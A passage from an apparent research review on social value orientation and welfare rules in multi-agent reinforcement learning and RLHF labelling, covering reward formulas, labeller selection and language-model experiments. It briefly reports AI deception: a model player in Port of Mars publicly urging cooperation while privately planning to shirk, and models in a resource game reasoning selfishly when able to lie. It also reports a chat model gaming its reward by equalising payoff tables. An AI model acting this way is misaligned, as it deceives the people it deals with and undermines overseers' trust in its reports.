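An SVO angle can also serve as a target for how rewards should be divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, defined an agent's reward angle as the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by its own. The agent then maximised

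$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(\vec{R})\right|,$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward, $\theta(\vec{R})$ is the reward angle that actually occurred, and $w$ sets the size of the penalty for missing the target $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$.

The reward angle depends only on the ratio between the two rewards, so a 45° target penalizes unequal shares whatever their total. Outcomes (1, 1) and (3, 3) both match the target and carry no penalty, so they differ in score only through the agent's own reward. If the other agent's reward then rises from 3 to 5, the angle moves to 59° and the penalty grows, even though neither agent's reward has fallen. The weighted-payoff rule at 45° would raise the score from 4.24 to 5.66, because it weights both rewards equally and so favors a larger total.

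McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in two apple-collecting games, each played by five agents at a time. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples stops growing back once the agents have eaten all of it. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing. In uniform populations, every agent had the same angle, either 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the angles varied around an average. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

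| Population | HarvestPatch: group reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists collected plenty of apples but shared them unequally. Each agent aimed for outcomes in which the others got the reward, which they could not all achieve at once. Most agents supported the group while a few took the apples. The mixed populations around 75° avoided most of this inequality and did far better in Cleanup.

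The researchers concluded that variety helps, and the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones. But they didn't train a uniform population at 75°, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of a high average angle. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations earned only slightly more.

Later work largely replaced the target with the weighted sum. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used the sum for agents playing Coins, a game in which any coin gives the collector 1 but a coin of the other player's colour also costs that player 2. Taking such a coin scores cos θ − 2 sin θ, which is negative above 26.6°. Agents at 0° took every coin they could, while agents at 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone. In the first of three studies, 101 people played with both kinds and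 rated the 45° agents as warmer. The participants preferred the 45° agents as partners even when the researchers made half of those agents' moves random and left the 0° agents at full skill.

The same angle can still mean different weights in different papers. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds the weighted sum to the agent's own reward instead of replacing that reward with the sum. In a single-round game with the added term at full strength, a nominal 45° gives a weight of 1.71 on the agent's own payoff and 0.71 on the other's, which is an effective angle of 22.5°. By the thresholds above, that agent would exploit a cooperator. Readers need the formula as well as the angle to compare results.

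Mohamed and colleagues mainly wanted to remove the need to see other agents' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it observes them doing. In all three of their games, the best agents of this kind produced more for the group than purely self-interested ones. Like Morri and colleagues' method, though, this one can give wrong estimates of the others' payoffs when agents value things differently.

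### Inequity aversion

A weighted sum takes no account of how equal the payoffs are. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different rule, inequity aversion, which subtracts a penalty for any gap between the payoffs. For two agents it is

$$U_1 = u_1 - \alpha \max(u_2 - u_1, 0) - \beta \max(u_1 - u_2, 0),$$

where α is agent 1's dislike of being behind and β its dislike of being ahead. In larger groups, the penalties are averages over the other agents.

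The outcomes (6, 6) and (12, 0) have the same total, so equal weights leave them tied. Inequity aversion assigns a utility of 6 to the first and 12 − 12β to the second, so it favours the even split if β is above 1/2. An SVO angle above 45° also favours the even split here, so this pair alone can't distinguish a generous labeller from an egalitarian one, but adding the reverse outcome, (0, 12), can.

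| Rule | (12, 0) | (6, 6) | (0, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO weight, 25° | 10.88 | 7.97 | 5.07 |
| SVO weight, 45° | 8.49 | 8.49 | 8.49 |
| SVO weight, 60° | 6.00 | 8.20 | 10.39 |
| Inequity aversion, α = 0.8, β = 0.6 | 4.80 | 6.00 | −9.60 |

The outcome (6, 6) is halfway between the other two, so its weighted score is always the average of theirs and cannot exceed both at any angle. A labeller who prefers (6, 6) to both is following some other rule, and a reward model restricted to weighted sums would misrepresent those labels.

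The two rules also train different behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the same α and β, mutual cooperation scores 3 and defecting on a cooperator scores 2, so agent 1 should cooperate with a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector scores −4 and mutual defection scores 1, so agent 1 should defect against a defector. Labels at 25° reward the opposite choice in each case. Defecting against a defector protects agent 1 from exploitation, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

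Inequity aversion can also favour an outcome that is worse for everyone. With α at 0.8, agent 1's labeller prefers (6, 6) to (7, 12), because the penalty for being 5 behind is 4 and the gain in payoff is only 1. A weighted sum with positive weights never does this. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the two penalties have separate effects in longer games. Agents that dislike being ahead take a share of work such as cleaning the river, while agents that dislike being behind have a reason to punish those who take more.

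Human labellers are likely to include both people who want equal payoffs and people who want the largest total. The slider's six main questions barely distinguish them, since a person who always minimises the gap scores 37.48°, within the range for people who maximise the total. Murphy and colleagues therefore added nine optional questions. In one, the options run from (100, 50) to (70, 100). Someone who wants the largest total picks the second end, for a total of 170, while someone who wants equality picks about 81 each, for a total of 162. Of 79 people who answered prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to equality and 45% were closer to the largest total.

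Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine altruism and fairness in one formula, $(a\,u_1^{\rho} + (1-a)\,u_2^{\rho})^{1/\rho}$ for two agents with positive payoffs. The weight $a$ sets how much an agent's own payoff counts relative to the other's, and lowering $\rho$ below 1 favours equality. With $a$ and $\rho$ both at 1/2, (6, 6) scores 6, while (12, 0) and (0, 12) each score 3. But (7, 12) scores 9.3, so the rule does not prefer the equal outcome (6, 6) when both agents would be worse off. In Cleanup and a similar harvesting game, agents trained this way earned more as a group, and had more equal payoffs, than either self-interested or inequity-averse agents.

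## Setting the social value orientation of human and LLM labellers

A developer who wants labels that reflect a particular social value orientation can recruit people who have it, give their labels extra weight, or ask any labeller to rank outcomes as such a person would. With a language model, the developer can state the orientation in the prompt or supply example choices to follow.

### Selecting and reweighting people

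Selecting labellers by orientation starts with the slider test, but some orientations are rare. *Future of nature, our future* gave the test to 150 people in Poland and 151 in Sweden. Of the 301, 242 were prosocial, 54 individualistic, three altruistic and two competitive. At that rate, a developer who wanted 20 altruists would have to test about 2,000 people. Psychologists have the same difficulty, and they commonly merge altruists with prosocials and competitors with individualists, as *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* does. Even an unmerged prosocial group is too broad for some purposes, because it can include people who would exploit a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

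The choice of test may matter too. *Neural mechanisms of the mood effects on third‐party responses to injustice* used an older test, which sorted 60 people into 22 prosocials, 21 individualists and 17 competitors. Some of the contrast may come from testing different people.

Reweighting keeps every labeller but changes how much each label counts when the developer fits the reward model. To make individualists count for half the labels in the Polish sample, the developer would multiply each individualist's labels by 2.3 and everyone else's by 0.64. This takes little extra work, but it works poorly for rare types. To make altruists count for a quarter of the labels, the developer would have to count the single Polish altruist as 37.5 people, and that person's quirks would become part of the training goal.

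A weighted mixture of two types of labeller also doesn't behave like a single labeller with an intermediate orientation. Suppose some labellers consistently follow agent 1's payoff and the others consistently follow the sum. The share of labels for cooperation is then the same for (3, 3) against (5, 0) as for (3, 3) against (3.1, 0). A single labeller at 25° would accept exploitation when agent 1 gains 2 from it, but not when agent 1 gains only 0.1. Reweighting changes the relative size of the two groups, but neither group makes this distinction.

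Screening labellers by questionnaire doesn't seem to find more reliable ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether demographic, psychological and behavioural traits predicted how inconsistent annotators were in two datasets. The effects were too small to justify screening or weighting annotators by these traits. The analysis covered only consistency, so social value orientation could still predict which outcome a person picks.

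A more basic doubt about selection is that the slider measures how people trade their own money against someone else's, and most labellers have no money in the outcomes they rank. An individualist who compares (3, 3) with (5, 0) for two strangers has no self-interest to follow, and their score doesn't indicate which stranger they would favour. *The influence of social value orientation and group relations* cites evidence that prosocial people dislike unequal splits more than self-interested people do and more often reject unfair offers, but those people were judging offers made to themselves. The experiment with 60 people is closer to labelling, because they responded to the unfair treatment of others. It found no significant difference involving orientation, though with 17 to 22 people of each type it could easily have missed a moderate one.

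### Instructing people

Giving labellers instructions avoids the supply problem. A developer could ask any labeller to rank outcomes as agent 1 would if it valued a unit for agent 2 about half as much as a unit for itself, which corresponds to a social value orientation angle of 26.6°.

It is uncertain whether people would comply, but they can learn other ranking rules. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared routes in a delivery game where a vehicle gains and loses points. One rule ranked routes by total points, and another by regret, meaning how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best available ones. Showing people the numbers a rule used, or training them to calculate those numbers, shifted their labels towards that rule. Rewording the question helped only for some rules and settings.

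The researchers then trained people in one game and collected their labels in another. The total-points rule carried over and the regret rule did not, probably because the harder calculation tired people out. Weighting two payoffs and adding them is closer in difficulty to totalling points, so training in it may also carry over. However, neither rule asked anyone to favour one agent over another. A labeller told to mark exploitation as the better outcome may resist, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators overrode their own judgments to instil norms in a system they knew they were training.

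Which of these methods is appropriate depends on why the developer wants human labels at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for.
- **Evidence:** annotators supply information about some fact, such as what a community finds offensive.
- **Authority:** annotators settle what the system should do, as representatives of a wider population.

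Instructing labellers to use a chosen angle is a form of extension, so the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong and test labellers against the designers' own answers. Where the payoffs are known, the designers can calculate those answers exactly with the weighted-payoff formula. Selecting individualists makes sense for gathering evidence about what individualists prefer, but it would undermine any claim to authority, which in Coyne's account rests on a random or representative sample. Reweighting could support that claim if it brought a skewed pool back to the population's proportions, but would damage it if the developer used it to reach a preferred angle.

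### Language models told to adopt an orientation

In an early attempt to set the orientation of language models, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models to take on each of the four orientations in turn. Each model described a person with, say, altruistic values, agreed to pretend to be that person, and wrote a goal for the task. It then answered Zhang and colleagues' version of the slider questions, described above. Nearly all the models did well on the prosocial target, but most missed the altruistic and competitive ones. GPT-4 did best overall.

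One of their transcripts shows an error that would be serious in a labeller. A model playing an altruist reached the question where its own payoff is 85 whatever it picks. It chose (85, 50) over (85, 85) and explained that this gave the other person 85 coins, mixing up the two payoffs. It had also written that its goal was for both people to get an equal share, which is closer to a prosocial aim than an altruistic one. The models are old, and newer ones probably make such mistakes less often. But the test was narrow, since it only checked whether a model told its orientation could reproduce that orientation on the questionnaire that defines it.

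In October 2026, Saponara and colleagues tested whether an orientation carries over from the slider to a game. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever ends the game takes three-quarters of it.

| Turn | Player who decides | Payoffs if that player takes (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 |
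| 2 | B | 20, 60 |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 |
| 4 | B | 40, 120 |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 |
| 6 | B | 60, 180 |
| Nobody takes, zero-end version | | 0, 0 |
| Nobody takes, fair-end version | | 140, 140 |

In either version, a self-interested B takes at turn 6. A self-interested A expects this and takes at turn 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so A takes 30 at turn 1 and leaves B with 10.

The human comparison data came from an earlier experiment in which 164 people played the zero-end version and 162 the fair-end version. The players' slider answers gave 56 distinct profiles. For each profile, the researchers put the six slider choices, the resulting angle and the name of its category in a model's prompt, and told the model to act accordingly. They then read off the model's probability of taking at each turn and averaged across profiles, giving common profiles more weight. The eight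 models, all with reasoning switched off, were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5.

| | Zero-end | Fair-end |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without profiles | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Average error with profiles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction per model | 25% | 36% |
| Models further from the human pattern than a random player, even with profiles | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

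The error is the average gap between a model's probability of taking and the human one. Profiles reduced the error, but a player who tosses a coin at every turn (last row) imitated people in the zero-end game better than most of the models did. Without profiles, the models tended to be much more rigid than people. For example, Gemma 4 took at almost every turn, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game.

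The best results, including one from GPT-5.4 Mini, had an error of about 0.1. But GPT-5.4 Mini had a success rate below 23% on a comprehension test about the game's payoffs. A close match to human play therefore doesn't show that a model worked out how each move would affect each player, which a labeller has to do.

Higher angles made the models less likely to take at every turn except the last one of the zero-end game. There they made taking slightly more likely, which is sensible because passing leaves both players with nothing. On the last turn of the fair-end game, though, the effect was weaker than the weighted-payoff rule requires. B can give up 40 there so that A gains 80, so someone who follows the rule should take at any angle below 26.6° and pass at any angle above it. In the curve that Saponara and colleagues fitted to all the models together, the chance of taking falls only from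 about 54% at 8° to 33% at 37°. Pooling the models would hide any sharp switches by individual ones, but as a group they used the angle as a general hint about cooperativeness rather than as a weight.

The researchers also gave the models the slider test without any profile. Asking a model to predict a participant's choices rather than make its own raised the average score, and GPT-5.4 moved from self-interested to prosocial. Listing the options in reverse order tended to lower the score, although GPT-5.4's rose. The scores didn't predict how the models played by default. A developer who leaves the orientation unspecified may therefore get labels that depend on the layout of the question.

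### Numbers, category names and examples

Each prompt contained the choices, the angle and the category name, so the experiment can't show which of them affected the models. The angle and the category name can conflict for a labeller, since 25° counts as prosocial on the slider but favours exploiting a cooperator when used as a weight. A model told that it is prosocial with an angle of 25° could reasonably give either label.

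Example choices could avoid this ambiguity, but the six slider answers are poor examples because people with quite different weights can give the same six answers. Two better-chosen examples would narrow the range. For example, someone who gives up 2 so that another person gains 5, but refuses to give up 1 so that the other gains 2, must have a weight between 21.8° and 26.6°.

A developer with access to a model's internals might be able to set its orientation by adjusting internal features instead of prompting. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts that were identical except for a generous or selfish persona to find features linked to how much money a model gives away, then tested whether those features affect the model's choices. However, generosity with the model's own money is again different from ranking other people's payoffs.

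### Orientation in longer games

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) used a prompt that stated the social value orientation angle and explained the scale and its categories. They used Port of Mars, a game about five residents of a Martian settlement. Each round, the settlement loses 25 points of health, and each player has ten units of time to spend on repairs or on scoring points. If health reaches zero, everyone dies and nobody wins. Keeping health steady takes five units of repair time per player per round, before any random disasters.

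One model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, played all five residents, with social value orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The −15° player spent about three units a round on repairs and finished with 10 points on average, while the 60° player spent about seven and finished with 4. The −15° player also used 60% of its chances to score points at the settlement's expense, compared with 20% for the 60° player.

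The settlement survived in 81% of games, far more often than in recent experiments with people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have a cooperative tendency that the prompt cannot fully override. They also suggest that the planning meeting before each round may have helped, and survival dropped to 71% when they removed it. Both could be partly right. If the first is even partly right, stating an angle in the prompt would move a model's behaviour in the right direction but leave it more cooperative than the developer intended.

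The players' statements were a poor guide to their orientation. When the −15° player was the leader, it urged the others to put the settlement's health first while privately planning to contribute as little as possible. A developer checking a model labeller should therefore judge it by its labels and not rely on its explanations.

A model's apparent orientation can also shift with its position, even when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular orientation. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a model draw money from a shared pool that regrew each round. Three copies moved first, and the fourth was either a boss, who faced the same limit as the others, or a king, who could take everything that was left. In a third version, the king also announced the size of the pool and could lie about it. Two people classified 360 samples of the models' written reasoning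 as prosocial or individualistic, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). The table gives the share classified as prosocial for three of the six models.

| Model and role | Boss game | King game | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, subordinate | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, in power | 78% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5, subordinate | 90% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-5, in power | 80% | 25% | 0% |
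| o3, subordinate | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| o3, in power | 83% | 78% | 14% |

Borah concludes that subordinates reason more prosocially than those in power. This isn't true of o3 in the first two games or of GPT-4o in the second, and each percentage comes from only about ten samples. The drop among kings who could lie is much larger and appears in all three models.

Some of the reasoning classified as prosocial may have been prudence, because a selfish king who wanted the pool to last would also have taken little until the final round. GPT-4o's king took about $15 a round for eleven rounds and then about $75 in the last, explaining that sustainability no longer mattered.

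### Playing by an orientation and labelling by one

In all these game experiments, the model chose moves for itself or predicted a player's moves. A move depends on the player's weight, on what the player expects others to do, and on how far ahead it looks. A labeller comparing (3, 3) with (5, 0) needs only the weight. Labelling might therefore be easier, although a labeller also has to treat one stranger's payoff as its "own" and the other's as "other", without mixing them up across thousands of comparisons.

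The slider test is the closest in form to labelling because it asks for a ranking of payoff pairs, but the model is one of the two recipients. Elections are also similar to labelling. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave leadership candidates different orientations and had other agents vote on their plans for a shared resource. The voters most often chose candidates whose orientation was to maximise the group's reward. But the voters, who did the ranking, had no assigned orientation and were themselves affected by the result.

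Research on fairness has mostly had language models judge from outside. According to *Fair Like Us?* (2026), earlier studies of how models allocate resources cast them as outside planners, and it was the first to make the model one of the recipients and compare it with people on identical problems. Other work has models play with an assigned orientation, but very little combines that with judging from outside.

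### The missing experiment

No study appears to have trained agents on preference labels from humans or models whose social value orientation had been set. The closest studies either use no labellers or do not consider social value orientation.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* generates its training examples from utility functions, so it has no labeller. But it shows that a preference taught through small games can carry over to other tasks. When its GPT-4o agents set prices against a competitor, with a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested agent charged the equilibrium price and the moral agent charged well below it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses comparisons from simulated agents that weight several values differently. It groups agents with similar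 weights and learns a separate set of weights for each group, which avoids averaging incompatible labels. However, the weights apply to different values, not to different people's payoffs.

A good first experiment would use the Prisoner's Dilemma and ask labellers with no stake in the game to compare joint outcomes on agent 1's behalf, at social value orientations of 5°, 25° or 45°. The 25° condition would be the most informative, because the correct move there depends on what agent 2 does, and a labeller who merely associates higher angles with niceness would get it wrong.

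At each angle, a program would generate one group of labels by applying the formula with the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Separate groups would come from language models given only the weight, only the category name or only example choices, and from people given written instructions. Another group would come from people chosen by their slider scores and given no instructions, to test whether selection alone affects the labels. The experimenters would also vary the payoffs, shuffle the order of the outcomes and swap which agent comes first.

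They could then estimate the weight that best explains each group's labels and compare it with the one they asked for. By the Bradley–Terry formula, labellers should prefer (3, 3) to (5, 0) about 15% of the time at 5°, 37% at 25° and 67% at 45°, so about a hundred labels at each angle would be enough to distinguish even the two closest rates.

Next, the experimenters would fit a reward model to each group's labels and train agents on it. They would also train other agents directly on the formula. If the estimated weight is right but the two sets of agents play differently, the problem is in the reward model or the training. If the estimated weight is wrong, the labellers didn't follow the orientation.

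A second stage would replace the numbers with written descriptions, such as two negotiated contracts or two ways of sharing out a week's work. When the payoffs are known, a program can apply the formula more cheaply and accurately than any labeller. People and language models are useful when someone has to judge how good an outcome is for each party before weighing the parties' interests. Labellers who follow an orientation when given numbers might not follow it when they also have to make that judgement.

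## Labels that add up everyone's welfare

A welfare label ranks joint outcomes by a function of all the agents' payoffs, and no agent counts as the "self". Three functions are common. For an outcome $x$ they are

$$\text{sum: } \sum_i u_i(x), \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i u_i(x), \qquad \text{product: } \prod_i u_i(x).$$

Take two outcomes, X = (10, 2) and Y = (6, 5). X has the higher sum, 12 to 11, so a label based on the sum favors X. Y has the higher minimum, 5 to 2, and the higher product, 30 to 20, so a label based on either of those favors Y. Moving from Y to X raises agent 1's payoff by four units and lowers agent 2's by three. The sum rises because the gain exceeds the loss, but the minimum falls whenever a trade hurts the worst-off agent. The product depends on proportional changes, and it falls here because agent 1's payoff rises by two-thirds while agent 2's falls by more than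 half.

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) places all three rules in one family. For positive payoffs and an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the rule adds up $u_i^\alpha$. An exponent of 1 gives the sum, and as the exponent falls to 0 the rule comes to rank outcomes as the product does. For negative exponents the sign of the total is reversed, and the ranking approaches that of the minimum as the exponent falls towards minus infinity. A mild concern for equality reverses the label for X and Y, which switches at an exponent of about 0.66.

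Scoring outcomes by their minimum payoff ties (5, 5) with (5, 100), so labellers often use a version called leximin, which breaks ties by the next-lowest payoff. Scoring by the product fails when payoffs are negative, since (−2, −3) would score 6 and beat (1, 1).

### What each rule has to know about payoffs

The rules also require different assumptions about how payoffs are measured. The table keeps agent 1's payoffs fixed and changes the unit or starting point of agent 2's.

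| Agent 2's payoffs | X | Y | Sum prefers | Minimum prefers | Product prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (10, 2) | (6, 5) | X | Y | Y |
| In units a fifth the size | (10, 10) | (6, 25) | Y | X | Y |
| Counted from 10 lower | (10, 12) | (6, 15) | X | X | X |

Changing the unit of one agent's payoffs can change how outcomes rank by sum but not by product, because multiplying that agent's payoffs by 5 multiplies every product by 5. The ranking by product can change if an agent's zero point moves, which leaves the ranking by sum the same. Either change can alter the ranking by minimum.

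Preference labels depend only on differences in reward, so they don't supply a zero point. They don't supply a common unit either.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding payoffs that doesn't assume anything about adding. It has three premises:

1. Each agent ranks gambles by their average payoff, as the axioms of expected-utility theory require.
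2. The labeller's own ranking obeys the same axioms, so the labeller gives every outcome a welfare number and ranks gambles by the average of that number.
3. If every agent is indifferent between two options, so is the labeller. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the labeller's welfare number is a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs, plus a constant.

A choice between a certain (5, 5) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) shows how the premises rule out the alternatives to the sum. Each agent averages 5 either way, so by premises 1 and 3 the labeller is indifferent. By premise 2, the welfare of (5, 5) must then equal the average welfare of the other two outcomes. The sum meets this condition because it is 10 for all three outcomes. The minimum is 5 for (5, 5) and 0 for the other two, and the product is 25 and 0 respectively, so a labeller who uses either rule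 has to give up a premise.

Some people would give up one of the premises. The economist Peter Diamond objected to premise 2 in 1967. Suppose two people have equal claims to one indivisible item. Giving it to either is equally good, so by premise 2 tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to the first person. But the coin toss gives both a chance, which many people think is fairer. An egalitarian can instead reject premise 3 and prefer the certain (5, 5) to the coin toss that is sure to leave one agent with nothing. The usual reply is that this preference benefits neither agent, since both regard the options as equally good.

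Amartya Sen objected that payoffs that predict how an agent gambles don't have to measure how well off it is. If they don't, the theorem shows only that the labeller's ranking can be written as a sum, not that the labeller is adding up welfare. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Pareto indifference alone permits zero or negative weights, and equal weights require a further premise that one unit of payoff means the same for every agent.

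In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of people's utilities. But they estimate those utilities from how consistently people choose one option over another, while Harsanyi's come from choices between gambles, so the two scales may not match.

### The scale problem

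Labels reveal an agent's rewards only relative to the noise in its labeller's choices. Suppose two agents have equal amounts at stake in a comparison. Agent 1's labeller picks the outcome that is better for agent 1 in 88% of cases, and agent 2's labeller, who is more careless, picks the one that is better for agent 2 in 62%. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives reward differences of

$$\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.5.$$

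A sum of the two learned rewards therefore counts agent 1 four times as heavily as agent 2. If one outcome is better for agent 1 by one stake and another is better for agent 2 by three stakes of the same size, the learned sum favours agent 1's outcome, because it counts agent 1's gain as 2.0 and agent 2's as 1.5.

Collecting more labels or repeating the same question doesn't help, because the percentages are already exact. In the extreme case, a labeller such as a program never makes a mistake. The best-fitting reward difference is then infinite, and only the developer's limit on the size of the rewards keeps that agent from outweighing everyone else.

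A developer could rescale each agent's rewards to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. This removes the effect of noise, but it also treats an agent that could lose a day's pay as having the same stake as one that could lose a cent. The developer could instead add some comparisons with a known common stake, such as two sums of money, and use them to calibrate each labeller. That works if the money matters equally to both parties and the labellers are as careless when comparing sums of money as they are in their other comparisons.

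The product avoids the problem of scale, since multiplying one agent's rewards by four doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. However, it requires a zero point for each agent's rewards.

### Learning each party's reward separately

Zhong and colleagues begin with a case where pooling everyone's labels fails. Half the population values option A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, and the other half values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. If people always pick the option they prefer, every pair splits the population evenly, so a single reward model scores all three options the same. A system that chooses at random gives people 0.63 on average, while always choosing C would give everyone 0.9.

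The example depends on noise-free labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who barely prefer A to C would often pick C by mistake, while people who strongly prefer C would rarely pick A, so about 59% of the pooled labels would favour C. Noise therefore carries some information about the strength of preferences, although it also causes the scale problem.

Multi-party RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) fits a separate reward function for each party. It assumes that the parties care about a small set of shared features in different proportions. Everyone's labels help to identify the features, so each party's own labels only have to determine how much weight it gives each feature. The method then works out a range of plausible rewards for each party and picks the policy with the highest welfare in the worst plausible case. Welfare can be the sum, the product or the minimum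 of the parties' rewards.

For the product and the minimum, Zhong and colleagues set each agent's zero at the reward of its worst available option. The dataset then has to cover those worst options as well as the best policy, whereas the sum only requires covering the best policy. This choice of zero also makes labels depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose the choices are X, Y and an outcome that gives both agents 0. Y has the higher product. Adding the option (0, −10) lowers agent 2's zero by 10 (last row of the table above), and X then has the higher product. Zhong and colleagues also allow each agent's zero to be its reward under a reference policy, which is close to the disagreement point used in bargaining.

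The scale problem still affects the sum here. Zhong and colleagues apply the same Bradley–Terry formula to every party, with no term for how noisy each one is, so any difference in noise between them ends up in the rewards. They assume that the parties' reward weights are of broadly similar size, which limits the distortion but doesn't remove it. Their work is purely theoretical and doesn't measure how large the distortion would be with real labellers.

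### What pooled labels do to welfare

Standard RLHF pools the labels and ignores who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the resulting model has the same average effect on each person as one that picks a labeller at random for every question and copies that person's label. This holds if the training questions resemble the ones the model later faces and the model answers with the probabilities it has learned.

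Pooling agents' labels can give a different ranking from summing their payoffs, because an agent can't label an outcome as better more than 100% of the time, however much it gains. Suppose two agents each gain 3 from outcome A, while a third gains 10 from outcome B. The total gain is larger for B, by 10 to 6. The first two agents label A as better 95% of the time, and the third almost always labels B as better. If each agent supplies a third of the labels, 64% favour A. A gain of 3 already produces nearly unanimous labels, so the third agent's much larger gain adds little to B's share.

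Fitting a separate reward for each agent could recover the third agent's gain of 10, but not from this pair alone. That agent would pick A only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a developer would have to infer the size of the gain from comparisons between other outcomes whose rewards are closer together.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that choosing by random labeller can lose nearly all the achievable welfare, measured as the gain over tossing a coin. In the worst cases, as in the example above, a small group cares a great deal and a large group mildly disagrees. The loss was limited in the four datasets they examined, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength. Some of that difference may come from the scale problem, because the researchers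 estimated strength from consistency.

Among the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers, maximising the sum also left some worse off than a coin toss would, as did standard RLHF and choosing a labeller at random. To address this, Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise the sum subject to a floor on each person's welfare. With X and Y, a floor of 3 on agent 2's average payoff allows the system to choose X two-thirds of the time, for an average total of 11.67 instead of 12. They prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. Here agent 2's weight rises from 1 to 4/3, where X and Y tie and the system can mix them. In the chatbot data, the floors lowered average welfare somewhat, mainly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences.

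"Welfare" in these datasets means that decisions match a person's opinions. The people who ranked kidney patients weren't waiting for a kidney themselves.

### A product of user and model welfare

In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chat assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The reward is the square root of the product of the user's and the model's welfare scores. Taking the square root keeps the reward on the same scale as the scores without changing the ranking.

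Half of the user's welfare is answer quality, and the other half is a reward for short answers and short reasoning. The model's welfare is 40% answer quality, 20% brevity and 40% a score for reasoning in the required format, which includes writing out a payoff table for both parties. "Model welfare" is therefore a set of the designers' goals, and the two parties' interests overlap heavily. During training, the model sometimes removed the conflict it was supposed to resolve by giving both parties identical payoffs in every cell of the table, and the researchers had to penalise it for doing so.

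They compared the result with a model trained on an equally weighted sum of the same two scores.

| Test questions | Trained on the sum: user, model | Total | Trained on the product: user, model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.918 | 0.417, 0.611 | 1.028 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 1.177 | 0.465, 0.753 | 1.218 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 1.416 | 0.656, 0.816 | 1.472 |
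| Safety | 0.620, 0.804 | 1.424 | 0.622, 0.824 | 1.446 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the product raised "social welfare" by 7.2% on average over the best alternative, but they measured social welfare by the same formula they had trained on. More surprisingly, the table shows that the model trained on the product also has the higher sum on all four sets, so the model trained on the sum can't have come close to maximising its own objective. The product may be easier to learn from, at least in this setup. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the two rules disagree, as they do about X and Y.

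Three people also rated answers from 1 to 5. The model trained on the product averaged 4.15, compared with 3.73 for one that had only learned to imitate good answers. The raters didn't score the model trained on the sum.

### Exaggerated preferences

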